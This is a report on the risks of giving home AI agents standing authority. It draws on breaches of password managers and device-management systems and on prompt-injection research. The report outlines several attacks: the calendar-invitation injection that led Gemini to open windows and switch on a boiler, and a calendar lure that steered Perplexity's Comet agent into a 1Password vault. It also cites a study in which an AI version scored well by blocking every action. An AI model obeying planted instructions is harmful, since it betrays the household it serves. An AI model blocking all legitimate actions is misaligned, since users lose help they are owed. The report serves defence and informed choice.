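# How much standing authority households should give AI agents that manage their devices, accounts and payments

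## What is standing authority, and how much do home agents hold today?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A tool is a function that another program provides for the agent, such as setting a thermostat, listing the cameras in a house or sending an email. Tools let a language model, which can otherwise only produce text, lock a door or order groceries within the permissions someone has given it.

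Per-task authority is permission to do one task, and it ends when the task does. Standing authority stays in force after the task for which the household granted it, so the agent can act again without asking. For example, a plumber let in for an afternoon has per-task authority over the house, while a cleaner with a key has standing authority.

Households have given devices a mild form of standing authority for decades. A heating timer, for example, acts without asking. But a timer only does what its owner set it to do, while an agent makes a new decision each time, based on what it has read in the meantime. What it reads may include a prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted there and that the agent follows as an instruction.

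An access token is a digital credential that lets an agent use an account without the password. It works like a hotel key card, which opens certain doors and can be cancelled by the front desk without changing the locks. The scope of a permission is its stated limit, such as the device, action, amount or period it covers. Admin rights are the power to change settings, add or remove users and devices, reset credentials or erase data.

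The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to find and call tools offered by other services. The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server. Google's *MCP Reference* describes it as a proxy that sits between an AI application and an outside service and translates the service's responses into a form the application can understand. A maker of home equipment can therefore build one server that every agent following the standard can use.

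### How a request reaches the heating

Suppose someone tells an agent, "turn the heating down when we leave". The request passes through six stages on its way to the thermostat, and each is a chance to check whether the agent is allowed to do this.

1. **The words.** The agent's app receives the sentence. The app could check who is speaking, since a guest or a small child may have no say over the heating.
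2. **The model.** The app gives the model the sentence and a list of available tools. The model picks a tool and fills in the values, say the hall thermostat and 16 degrees. The check is the list itself, because the model cannot call a tool that the home system does not offer. A written instruction such as "never go below 15 degrees" also has its effect here, but it is weaker: the model will usually follow it, and nothing stops the call if it does not.
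3. **The tool call.** The call is still inside the agent's app. The app can hold it back and show a confirmation prompt, a request that the user allow or deny this one action before it runs.
4. **The token.** The call travels to the home system's MCP server with the access token attached. The server can check that the token is genuine and still valid, which account it belongs to, and whether its scope covers thermostats.
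5. **The home system.** The system can apply rules of its own whatever the token allows, for instance that no outside agent may touch the locks.
6. **The device.** The thermostat may have a lowest setting that no command can override.

The confirmation prompt is the check that users see, and it depends on the agent's app. If a second program obtained the same token, its calls would reach the server without a prompt, but the checks on the token, in the home system and in the device would still apply.

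The words "when we leave" make the request a recurring one. The agent can monitor phone locations or door sensors itself and call the thermostat tool whenever the house empties. That requires standing authority over the heating and standing access to information about who is at home. Alternatively, the agent can write an automation, a fixed rule that the home system then runs by itself. Ask Home, the assistant in Google's Home app, can already create automations as well as control devices, according to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*.

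An agent needs only per-task authority to write the heating rule, and no access afterwards. But while it lasts, this permission is stronger than permission to adjust the heating, because a program that can write automations can often write them for any device in the house. A household that wants automatic heating can therefore give an agent standing permission to adjust it, or grant the broader permission only until the rule is written.

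### Four kinds of household authority

What an agent can do with a token depends on what the token opens. For a household the possibilities fall into four kinds:

- **Operating devices:** lights, heating, speakers, cameras, locks. Most of these actions are reversible, meaning that someone can undo them at little cost. A door that opens while everyone is away is an exception.
- **Acting in accounts:** email, calendars, school portals, the energy supplier's website. The effects reach people outside the home, and nobody can unread a message.
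- **Spending money:** buying, subscribing, transferring, whether through a card, a bank account or a shop that has the card on file.
- **Admin rights:** control over the home system and over the accounts and permissions of everyone who uses it.

Admin rights can create or remove the other three. A program that can add a user can give that user control of the locks. If it can reset a password, it can take over the account and any card saved there, and if it can delete users, it can shut the household out of its own system. Withholding the front door from an agent with admin rights therefore does little, because the agent could change the setting that keeps the door off limits.

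The kinds of authority also overlap in ways that permission screens are unlikely to spell out. An agent with access to a grocery account can spend money if the account has a saved card, even if nobody thought of that access as permission to spend. Access to an email inbox comes close to admin rights, since password-reset links arrive there. All four kinds involve reading. An agent that can only read may still see bank balances, camera footage and when the house is empty, though its access looks harmless because it changes nothing in the house.

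### Google Home MCP

Google Home MCP is the clearest case of a large company giving such authority to outside agents. This server lets agents control cameras, speakers, lights and other devices through Google's system. Google opened it to early access on 16 September 2026. According to Li (2026), in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*, Google mentions its own agent Antigravity, Anthropic's Claude, and the open-source agents Hermes and OpenClaw. Any other agent that supports MCP tools can also connect, so users must decide which agents are fit to run their homes.

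Connected home agents get broad access to a household's devices. Ben (2026), in *Claude darf jetzt das Licht schalten*, describes access to devices, their states and events. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, reports that a connected agent has access to every device and its event history, from Nest doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs that use Matter, a shared standard for home devices.

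In Google's examples of what early testers built, the agents mostly read data from the home. One agent summarises footage across several cameras, so a parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips. Another uses device history to count the week's loads of laundry or calculate how long the lights stayed on. Testers also had agents announce through a Home speaker that a long task had finished, and build custom dashboards to replace the Google Home app's screens.

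Google blocks agents from unlocking doors. This block is useful because it applies no matter which agent the user has connected or what that agent has read. But it still leaves the agent with a good deal of access, such as looking through the doorbell camera and telling whether anyone is home.

Setting up the connection takes some skill. According to Constantin, the user creates a Google Cloud project (a workspace for software developers), enables the Home API and configures a consent screen for OAuth, a widely used sign-in procedure. With OAuth, the user logs in to a service and approves a request. The service then issues the agent a token, so the agent never handles the password. The user must also obtain a client ID and secret, enter the correct return address for the agent, and publish the result as an app.

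Google suggests that users ask the agent to do this work. That is practical, but the agent would then be working inside the project that defines its own access, which effectively gives it admin rights. The prompt Google supplies for the task still pointed to a test address when Constantin wrote, two days after launch.

Google warns in its developer documentation, as quoted by Constantin, that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. The launch entry in Google's *Release notes* (2026) says that Home MCP lets personal agents interact with the home "safely". The two statements are compatible only if "safely" describes the connection and not the agent's judgement. The warning is more useful to a household deciding how much authority to grant, because it locates the risk in the agent, which Google does not control.

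Few households can use any of this so far. Early access is limited to subscribers to Google Home Premium Advanced, which costs $20 a month, in the United States and in English. The start date is not entirely clear, because Bonk (2026), in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard*, reported on launch day that subscribers would get the build "in the coming weeks". Google's release notes list no further change to Home MCP through 22 October.

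### Home Assistant, where the default is everything

Home Assistant is a free, open-source system that people run on their own hardware, and its users tend to be enthusiasts. *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) set out the project's cautious position, which made AI features optional and let users keep AI away from "mission-critical things they'd prefer it not to handle".

Users can still choose how much access to give an agent, but the default is now broad. According to Home Assistant's current documentation, *Model Context Protocol*, the main connection offers an agent every set of tools, including one that can read all devices, logs and history and "perform any action". The default also includes sets of tools that come with later additions to the system, so the agent's authority can grow without anyone making a new decision. A read-only setting is available but off by default.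 The user can also limit the agent to a narrower set called Device control, which reaches only the devices that the user has exposed to the voice assistant. People who connected an agent before these options existed keep their older settings.

By default, only an administrator can make the connection. This stops a guest or a teenager from connecting an agent to the whole house, but it also means that every agent connected in the default way uses an administrator's login. The safeguards on what the agent does with that login are largely in its own app. Claude, for example, asks for permission before calling any tools, according to Home Assistant's instructions.

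In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026), a technology writer, describes such a grant from the user's side. Years of adding and dropping gadgets had cluttered the system, and Bhutani wanted Claude to sort it out. Bhutani ran a small translating program on a Mac in the same house to keep the home server off the public internet. The readings presumably still left the house, since Claude runs in the cloud. Bhutani then created a Long-Lived Access Token in Home Assistant and pasted it into the Claude desktop app's settings file.

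Bhutani compares the token to a permanent passport that carries certain administrative controls but leaves the master password untouched. The comparison is fair. The agent never had the password, but it used a long-lived token for an audit, which is a temporary job. The token was stored in a file on a computer, so another program that could read the file could have used it. Once connected, Claude also had tools that an audit doesn't need. It could switch devices on and off, adjust the climate, control media players, handle timers and send notifications around the house.

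ha-mcp, an unofficial server for Home Assistant, goes further. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists its tools, which include ones for restarting the system, managing backups and, in beta, editing the configuration files and managing custom tools. These are admin rights. Socket's *ha-mcp*, a security firm's page on the same package, reports more than 95 tools and about 70,000 downloads a week, after a fall of roughly half. Downloads are a poor measure of how many households use the package, since one person may install it many times and automated systems install it too. They do suggest that more than a handful of hobbyists want what the package's own description calls "complete control".

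Connecting an agent has meanwhile become easier. *2026.10* (Nijhof, 2026), the October release notes, announced "connecting your AI in one click". In response, *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison à ChatGPT* (Grumiaux, 2026) advised readers to check what access they were granting before connecting. Later that month, Grumiaux tried Claude on a Home Assistant system and found that it ran the lamps and could operate a lock (*J'ai laissé une IA prendre le contrôle de ma maison connectée*, 2026). Google does not let Claude unlock a door. An agent's authority thus depends at least as much on the system it connects to as on the agent, so a household cannot judge that authority from the agent's name.

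### Changes since November 2026

Samsung may follow with "Agentic Home", an unreleased feature of its SmartThings home app. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Samsung is testing agentic SmartThings features to run smarter automations*, reported on 17 November that they had found references to it in the app's code. According to the text they found, the app would summarize what happened at home and suggest things to try. For example, if people usually switch on one device straight after another, it would propose an automation to link the two. Users could also set a goal in a sentence, such as cutting the electricity bill a bit.

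The code that Mehta and AssembleDebug published shows OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex as one choice of model, marked as a test feature, to which the app would send a summary of the home's records. This falls short of their suggestion that outside agents such as Codex might come to control devices. Samsung may never release any of it. If it ships in this form, most of the feature would observe and propose, and the user would still decide.

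Home Assistant's newest release, of 2 December, points toward broader authority. Nijhof (2026), in *2026.12*, announces "an AI assistant that helps you set up your home". If the assistant configures the home itself instead of only giving advice, it needs some admin rights. Homey, a smaller home platform, is moving in the same direction. It has introduced an MCP server for ChatGPT and Claude, but says that for now "this one's for the brave".

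### What households gain

People give agents this access because maintaining a connected home is tedious. Bhutani describes searching through hundreds of device entries to find out why a motion sensor lags or a light switch has failed, and putting the job off weekend after weekend. Claude could check the whole system at once. When asked about the main bedroom, it reported that the ceiling lights were at about 52% brightness, the air conditioning was running at 24.2 degrees, the media player was streaming and the humidity was 44%. Bhutani then had it search the entire device list for hidden clutter, dead entries and inconsistent names. This took some workarounds, but the results were better than Bhutani had expected, and Bhutani would do it again.

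This account comes from one satisfied enthusiast with an unusually messy system, and it includes no count of hours saved or of faults that a person would have missed. Grumiaux was less enthusiastic, finding that Claude's limits and the need to manage permissions took away some of the appeal. Managing permissions also takes up some of the time an agent saves.

Saving energy is the benefit with the most obvious monetary value. An agent that knows a household's habits could find more waste, such as heating an empty house, than a timer can. But there is even less evidence for this benefit. Samsung's energy goals exist only as text in an unfinished app, and neither Samsung nor Google has reported measured savings from its agent features.

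These benefits need less authority than the default grants provide. With read-only access, an agent can find a fault, count laundry loads, summarise a day's camera footage or spot a wasteful heating pattern. It needs permission to act to repair the fault or change the pattern, but often only once, after which a fixed rule can take over. Standing authority to act is useful mainly when each decision needs fresh judgement, such as setting the heating based on the weather, the electricity price and a visitor's late arrival.

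In a poll attached to Bhutani's article, 35% of 396 votes were for trusting AI with a smart home with read-only access and guardrails, 30% for full access, 19% for troubleshooting only, and 16% for not trusting it at all. The voters had chosen to read an article about Claude and Home Assistant, so they are probably keener on the idea than most people. Even so, most of them did not choose full access, which is the default for a new Home Assistant connection.

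## What do breaches of password managers and device management show about concentrated access?

AI agents with full access to a home are so new that few failures are on record. Password managers and mobile device management (MDM) software have had comparable power for years, and investigators have described some of their failures in detail. A password manager stores a person's logins in an encrypted vault that a single master password opens. MDM software lets an administrator configure, lock or erase many devices remotely, and schools and employers use it to manage thousands of tablets, laptops and phones.

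An agent with admin rights over a home resembles both a password manager and a device management system, because one credential reaches everything. In Home Assistant, an agent uses an administrator's login by default, and that login covers every device in the house, much as a master password covers every account in a vault. Such access is both convenient and dangerous because nobody has to obtain a second permission.

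### From one home computer to 1.6 million customers

The best-documented breach of this kind happened in 2022 at LastPass, a password manager that then had about 1.9 million UK users. The fullest account is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

LastPass kept backups of its customer database, vaults included, in Amazon's cloud storage. Downloading them took an Amazon access key and a separate storage key. LastPass kept the storage key in encrypted form among its source code, and the key to decrypt it in the work vaults of four senior engineers. An intruder therefore had to break into at least two places, which happened as follows:

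1. **The work laptop.** In August 2022 an attacker got into a software developer's laptop and copied 14 of LastPass's roughly 200 collections of source code. These included the storage key, still encrypted.
2. **The home computer.** On 12 August an attacker broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers through an outdated version of Plex, a program for streaming films and music. The flaw was three years old and its makers had long since fixed it, according to Information Age.
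3. **The master password.** The attacker installed a keylogger, which records what someone types, and captured the engineer's master password. A stolen cookie, a small file that marked the device as trusted, got the attacker past the login's second check.
4. **The keys.** The engineer's work vault held the Amazon access key and the missing decryption key. LastPass had replaced its Amazon keys between 16 and 18 August because of the first break-in, but the attacker exported the contents of the vault on 20 August, presumably with the new keys in it.
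5. **The copy.** Between 19 August and 22 September the attacker downloaded the backups.

Amazon's monitoring raised an alert on 15 October, which went to a mailing list with only one LastPass employee. The others on the list worked for a sister company, and the recipients were unsure who should deal with the alert. LastPass's security team heard about it 18 days later.

Palant (2023), a security researcher, concludes that the attackers learned from the first break-in that only four people held the keys, and so targeted one of them at home. The ICO, however, says that different attackers may have been behind the two incidents. Limiting the keys to four people was still sensible. The weak point was that one of the four opened the vault on a computer that also ran an old media server, the sort of program that households forget to update. Many home agents will have their tokens on a similar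 computer. The token in Bhutani's audit, for instance, was in a settings file on a Mac.

The ICO found that the attacker had taken personal data of 1,631,410 UK customers, and fined LastPass's UK company £1,228,283. It faulted LastPass for letting senior staff open their work vaults on personal devices and link their work and personal vaults, so that one master password opened both. LastPass has since banned its own employees from linking vaults, but its business customers can still require their employees to do so.

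In its statement on the fine, the ICO (2025) advised organisations that identify risks to restrict access to specific groups of users. That advice is incomplete, since LastPass had already restricted the crucial key to four people but had not restricted which computers they could use it on. A household can make the same mistake by choosing carefully which agent gets a token and then leaving the token on a shared family computer.

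### What encryption protected

The usernames, passwords and notes in the stolen vaults were still encrypted, because LastPass encrypts each vault on the customer's device with a key calculated from the master password and never receives either the key or the master password. The attacker could read the customers' names, billing addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, as well as the web addresses saved in the vaults. Those web addresses show which bank someone uses and whether they hold cryptocurrency, which helps a thief decide whose vault to work on first.

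A thief with a copy of a vault can also guess at the master password for years, and no website will block the attempts. LastPass makes each guess much slower by running the password through a scrambling calculation, 100,100 times by default in 2022 and 600,000 times now, but this does little for someone whose master password is short or common. Changing the master password after the theft does not help, because the stolen copy still opens with the old one. The customer has to change every password that was in the vault.

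Thefts that investigators link to the breach continued for more than two years. ZachXBT, who investigates cryptocurrency thefts, found that hackers took $12.38 million from LastPass users on 16 and 17 December 2024, according to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*. TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* mentions a string of six-figure thefts that researchers have linked to the breach. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the contents of a vault in unencrypted form. The thefts could still have resulted from the breach, because guessing the master passwords of individual vaults would leave no trace on LastPass's systems. But the link is an inference, and some victims may have lost their money in another way.

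Encryption also protects less if an attacker controls the password manager's servers instead of only copying their data. In *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues tested three companies' products against such an attacker. Across those products and 1Password, the researchers developed 27 successful attack scenarios, many of which could recover passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Password Managers Allow Hackers to View and Change Passwords*. These were demonstrations, and taking over a company's servers is harder than copying a backup, but they mean that customers are trusting the company as well as the encryption.

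Encryption protects a vault even less when an agent fills in passwords, because the vault has to be open while the agent works. In March 2026 The Decoder reported on an experiment in which researchers at the security firm Zenity used a manipulated calendar invitation to steer the agent built into Comet, Perplexity's web browser. The agent then used a 1Password user's unlocked vault to take over the whole account. The researchers didn't need a traditional security flaw, because the user had logged in and the agent was working in the same browser.

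According to Zenity, 1Password confirmed that the problem was in Perplexity's browser, not in its own product. Both companies released fixes, but users had to turn some of them on. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from alarming results, but both companies treated this one as real. It is safer for a household to keep the vault locked while an agent is browsing and have a person fill in the one login it needs.

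### Ordinary commands in the wrong hands

Device management systems normally let administrators erase devices remotely. If an employee leaves a phone on a train, an administrator can wipe it before a stranger reads the company's email. Anyone who gains control of an administrator's account can also wipe devices.

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased devices throughout Stryker, an American medical equipment maker with 56,000 employees. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported the same day, citing an unnamed source, that they appeared to have used the remote wipe feature in Microsoft Intune, a service for managing company devices. BleepingComputer's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed* cites a source who said the attackers created a new Global Administrator account and wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC. Handala, a group linked to Iran's intelligence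 ministry, claimed responsibility and said it had hit more than 200,000 systems. Neither figure is official, and Handala had an obvious reason to exaggerate its own.

The attackers did use malware, contrary to early headlines. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) first said that the company had found none, then on 23 March reported a malicious file that the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread. If the reports about Intune are right, the attackers still erased the devices with a legitimate command from an account authorized to give it, which virus scanners are not designed to stop.

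Stryker's ordering, shipping and manufacturing were down for weeks, and operations did not return to normal until the first week of April, according to Healthcare Dive. Some patients waiting for personalised implants had their procedures rescheduled. Stryker's defibrillators and hospital beds kept working because they operated independently of the company's network. A household can protect its burglar alarm in the same way by keeping it out of the system the agent manages.

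The failures at Mobile Guardian, a device-management company for schools, show even more clearly how much depends on what an account can do. Secondary schools in Singapore used its app to block gambling and pornography on students' devices and to limit screen time, much as parents do at home. Mobile Guardian had three failures within four months of 2024. Singapore's education minister explained them in a parliamentary reply, which the Ministry of Education published as *Mobile Guardian Device Management Application* (2024).

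In April an attacker got into Mobile Guardian's management portal because of poor password practices, and stole personal data. The portal could not change settings on students' devices, so the devices were unaffected. On 30 July some devices lost their internet connection or stopped working because a Mobile Guardian engineer had entered a wrong expiry date. On 4 August an attacker exploited another weakness and erased about 13,000 devices, roughly 8% of those that the country's secondary students used. The erased devices belonged to students at 26 schools, according to the ministry's first statement, *Mobile Guardian Device Management Application to be Removed from Personal Learning Devices* (2024). The Record reported that customers in North America and Europe also lost data.

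The intruder in April had an administrator's view of the system but no command that could harm a device. This is an example of least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. The July failure matters because a mistake made with concentrated access spreads as far as an attack. An agent can make such a mistake by misunderstanding a request, even if nobody has stolen anything.

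Security testing did not prevent the August attack. Mobile Guardian had strengthened its logins in May. In June it hired an outside tester, who found new weaknesses that the company was still fixing when the attack happened. Investigators afterwards found another weakness that could have let the attacker in. The ministry removed the app from every device and told parents how to use the iPads' built-in parental controls in the meantime.

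### Commands that nobody can undo

The ministry sent more than 300 extra engineers and other staff into Singapore's schools, and within weeks every erased device was working again. But about one in six devices lost some data, and more than 2,000 students lost notes and files, many of them shortly before national examinations. For under 5%, the ministry attributed the loss to the lack of a backup, so whether an erasure is reversible depends partly on whether someone had backed up the data.

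The Stryker attack apparently erased employees' own phones too. KrebsOnSecurity cites an Irish newspaper in which an unnamed employee said that every personal phone with Microsoft Outlook on it had been wiped. Zetter Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* quotes similar posts by people who said they worked there, which it could not confirm. One said they had lost all their personal data and could no longer log in to many accounts because the phone had also supplied the login codes.

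The attackers could reach the phones because their owners had enrolled them in the company's system. Forrester's *The Stryker Attack* points out that employees who do this commonly agree to let the employer lock or wipe the phone. Most of them probably wanted to read work email and did not think they were giving permission to delete their photographs. This form of standing authority is troublesome because people grant it once, for a small convenience, and it includes a power they will notice only when someone uses it.

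A week after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), advised organisations to give each administrator only the permissions needed for daily work and to use logins that a fake website cannot capture. It also advised requiring a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions, such as wiping devices. Under that rule, a thief with one stolen password could request a wipe but not carry it out.

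A rule requiring a second administrator's approval fails if the thief can create that administrator. According to BleepingComputer's source, the attackers at Stryker created an administrator account, so an approval rule for wipes alone might have delayed them by only a few minutes. CISA therefore recommends requiring approval for changes to administrators' roles as well. A household that copies the idea would need to make sure that its agent cannot add users or change the approval rule.

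In a home with two adults, one could ask for a phone to be erased and the other could approve it. Someone who lives alone could require approval from a second device, on an account that the agent cannot use. That would stop a hijacked agent from erasing the phone, but not prevent the owner's own mistake. The extra step would be a small burden, because few families erase a phone more than once every few years. Locking a phone does no lasting harm, so it needs no second approval, and one person can still lock a stolen phone while the other is asleep.

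### Account recovery as a way in

In *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (Honan, 2012), *Wired* technology writer Mat Honan describes how two hackers who wanted his three-letter Twitter name took control of several of his devices without guessing or stealing a password.

The hackers found his Gmail address on his website. Google's recovery page then showed them a partly hidden version of the Apple email address where it would send a password reset. Apple's telephone support would let callers into an account if they gave a billing address and the last four digits of a credit card. His billing address was in a public register of website owners. The hackers got the card digits by talking their way into his Amazon account, which displayed them because Amazon did not consider them secret.

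At 4:33 on a Friday afternoon, one of the hackers called Apple and received a temporary password despite failing to answer Honan's security questions. By 4:54 they had changed his Google password. They erased his iPhone at 5:00, his iPad at 5:01 and his laptop at 5:05, and deleted his Google account around the same time. Honan called Apple at 5:10. The hackers had no interest in his files and erased the devices only to stop him from getting back in.

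Apple said that its staff had not fully followed its own rules. *Wired* tried the same method on another account three days later, and it worked. These details are old, and the companies have had many years to change their procedures, but account recovery still has to let in people who have lost their password. It is therefore a second way into every account, often with weaker checks than the normal login. A household may guard its agent's token well and still lose control of the home system if someone can reset the account that issued the token.

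An agent with access to the family's email may be able to read and delete password reset messages. Honan's attackers immediately moved Apple's reset notice to the trash so that he would not see it. He concluded that he should have had a separate email address used only for account recovery. For a household with an agent, that would be an address the agent cannot access.

Honan also describes a safeguard that failed. Whoever erased a Mac remotely had to choose a four-digit code that could later reverse the process, and in his case the hackers chose it. He wanted Apple to require a second proof of identity when the feature was first set up, so that access to the account alone would not be enough to use it. CISA recommended something similar to companies 14 years later.

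By the time of an interview that Alabama Public Radio (2012) carried a few days after the attack, Honan had recovered his Google account but none of the data from his laptop, which included a year and a half of pictures of his daughter. Google could restore the account it had deleted, but Apple had no copy of the laptop's data.

### When concentration is worth the risk

The UK's information commissioner, John Edwards, still encouraged people to use password managers when he announced the fine, calling them "a safe and effective tool", according to Briefly's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*. His advice is sound because people who must remember dozens of passwords tend to reuse one, so a breach at one careless shop can expose their email and bank accounts. Their access is already concentrated in that one password, which every company they use it with has to protect. A manager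 lets them have a different password for each account, and many LastPass customers with strong master passwords probably lost only their contact details and a list of websites.

Singapore's ministry reached a similar judgment about device management. It dropped Mobile Guardian but planned to replace it by January 2025, because schools still needed a way to manage the devices.

Honan thought remote erasure made sense for phones, which people often lose, but less sense for a laptop, which he considered more likely to be attacked over the internet than stolen. A household can apply the same test to each power an agent requests, by comparing how often the power would be useful with how much harm an attacker could do with it.

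The case for password managers applies only partly to agents. A password manager has to hold all the passwords to replace the habit of reusing one, but an agent that runs the heating does not need to be able to erase a phone. A household that gives an agent both powers takes on the risk of concentrated access without the benefit that justifies that risk in a password manager.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

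Attackers had to steal credentials or exploit flaws to break into LastPass, Stryker and Mobile Guardian. An agent can cause harm even if nobody steals its token, because text it reads can mislead it, as in the Comet experiment, or because it misjudges what the user wanted. Strong passwords and careful storage don't prevent such harm. Encryption also offers less protection than it does for a password vault, because a stolen token works immediately for as long as it remains valid, while a thief can't use a stolen vault without working out the master password.

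In other respects the comparison overstates the risk from agents. A management console will erase 80,000 devices as readily as one. A language model may detect that such a request is unusual and refuse it or request confirmation, although a household should not count on this. An ordinary home is also a much less valuable target than a company that holds the vaults of more than a million people. That is only partly reassuring, because Honan's attackers went to considerable trouble for a username, and a company that runs agents for many households is as valuable a target as LastPass was.

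Households also have nobody assigned to watch for breaches. LastPass had a security team and automatic alerts, but a warning still took 18 days to reach the right people. In a family, the first sign of trouble may be a phone that restarts by itself, as Honan's did.

These incidents became known because they went badly, so a household cannot use them to estimate how likely such a failure is. They are better evidence of how far the damage spreads, which depends a good deal on the kind of authority an intruder gains. An intruder who can only switch lights and speakers is a nuisance, while one who takes over an agent with admin rights could do damage comparable to the LastPass or Stryker breaches.

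## How does an agent come to misuse the authority it was given?

An AI agent can misuse its authority without anyone breaking in. It may follow instructions that an outsider has planted in something it reads. It may make a mistake, including overreach, which means doing more than the user asked. Or a stranger may use its normal interface, such as a chat window or a microphone, to talk it into misusing its authority.

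The cause of misuse matters because a safeguard against one cause may do nothing about another. For example, a filter that removes planted instructions from emails won't help if the agent has misunderstood its owner.

### The calendar invitation that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistants switch on a boiler, open windows and control the lights in an apartment. They attacked only their own accounts. In outline, the attack worked like this:

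1. **The invitation.** The attacker sends the victim a meeting invitation with a title worded as an instruction to the assistant. If the victim's calendar accepts invitations from everyone, the meeting appears there by itself.
2. **The question.** The victim asks Gemini what is coming up this week.
3. **The mix-up.** The part of Gemini that handles the calendar passes the titles to a central model, which plans the work. The central model treats the planted title as something the user wants.
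4. **The delay.** Nothing happens until the victim says something ordinary, such as "thanks".
5. **The action.** The central model calls the part of Gemini that controls Google Home, which operates the device.

Google had tried to prevent this kind of chain by stopping the parts of Gemini from starting one another or sharing their working material. But each part had to return its results to the central model, and the planted text was passed along in those results. The calendar had no authority over the boiler, so the attack depended on one assistant having standing access to both.

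The attacker needed a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation. A household can make the attack harder by setting its calendar to accept invitations only from known senders, although Google warns that this may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. The setting does not help if the attacker is already a known sender, as a former partner or colleague might be.

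Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios. In some, the assistant operates the home devices, deletes calendar events, locates a phone, downloads a file to it, starts a Zoom call that films the user, or sends details of meetings or emails to the attacker. In others, it insults the user or passes on spam. A few of the 14 are not new demonstrations. Nassi and colleagues credit disinformation to an earlier researcher, and they argue that phishing and a self-spreading email worm are extensions of attacks that did work.

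They rated each threat by its likelihood and its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. They report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, though only 10 of the 14 threats they list (71%) have that rating. Nearly all the attacks were equally easy, so the ratings differ mostly because of the harm each threat could cause.

The researchers rated all three home-device attacks as minor for disruption to daily life, because anyone can close a window or switch off a boiler. But their overall ratings were high for the boiler and lights, and critical for the windows. A burglar could climb through an open window, or someone could photograph the person inside. A boiler might run for days if its owner is away. Even when an action is easy to reverse, its consequences may not be, so a household has to consider what could happen before anyone notices. A rule against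 unlocking doors, like the one in Google Home MCP, would not necessarily cover a motorised window.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair told Google about the attacks in February 2025. According to the full statement on their project's website, Google then required confirmation for risky operations, including device control and actions that cross from one app to another. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier, a program meant to recognise planted instructions. Google reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that its defences worked.

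Nassi and colleagues estimate that a set of five defences, which overlaps with Google's, would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. The estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it assumes that an attacker facing these defences would need expert knowledge, a cluster of specialised processors and months of work.

### How often planted instructions succeed now

The models have become much harder to fool since then, at least in the published tests of Anthropic's Claude. In a late 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rival models at the time, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had rates as high as 92%.

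By July 2026, no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports this result from the model's system card, where Anthropic publishes its safety tests. In a general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

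This is progress, and it gives households choosing an agent good reason to prefer a recent model. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a score of zero could still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Attackers also choose their methods after seeing which ones fail. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

How an agent operates can matter as much as which model it uses. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attacks was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. These figures are for an older model, but they suggest that an agent with a short list of home tools is safer than one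 that navigates the web by clicking.

How often attacks succeed can also depend on the agent's app. In browser tests of Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time after Anthropic added improved safeguards. A household that uses the same model through another company's app may not get those safeguards.

Defences can also be too specialised. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that against leading defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but a related attack using false data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

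### Defences for the home

Nassi and colleagues propose some defences that would suit a home agent well. The assistant would have to ask before controlling a device if it had just read material from outside. It could also show a short countdown with a cancel button, tell the user what it has done, and offer a button to reverse it. Nassi and colleagues did not measure how well any of these defences work, and they left the countdown out of their risk estimate because it relies on the user to stop the attack.

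*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents handle a related problem, which is that homes are full of speech and text nobody means as a command, such as television dialogue or a conversation between two people in the kitchen. The researchers acted out such scenes in a home and scored 17 video clips. The agent should have acted in only three of them.

The researchers compared AI models with simple detectors that respond to a wake word, a body pose or words on a screen. They worked out from the scripts, without running real detectors, that the detectors would have acted in all 17 cases. The AI models acted wrongly in at most four of the 14 cases where they should not have acted, and usually in one or none. But most versions took none of the three actions they should have taken, and the best took only one. No version raised the alarm when someone really fell.

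The most accurate AI version was right in 82% of these cases, a score it got by blocking every action. A household should therefore be wary of a product advertised only by how many attacks it stops.

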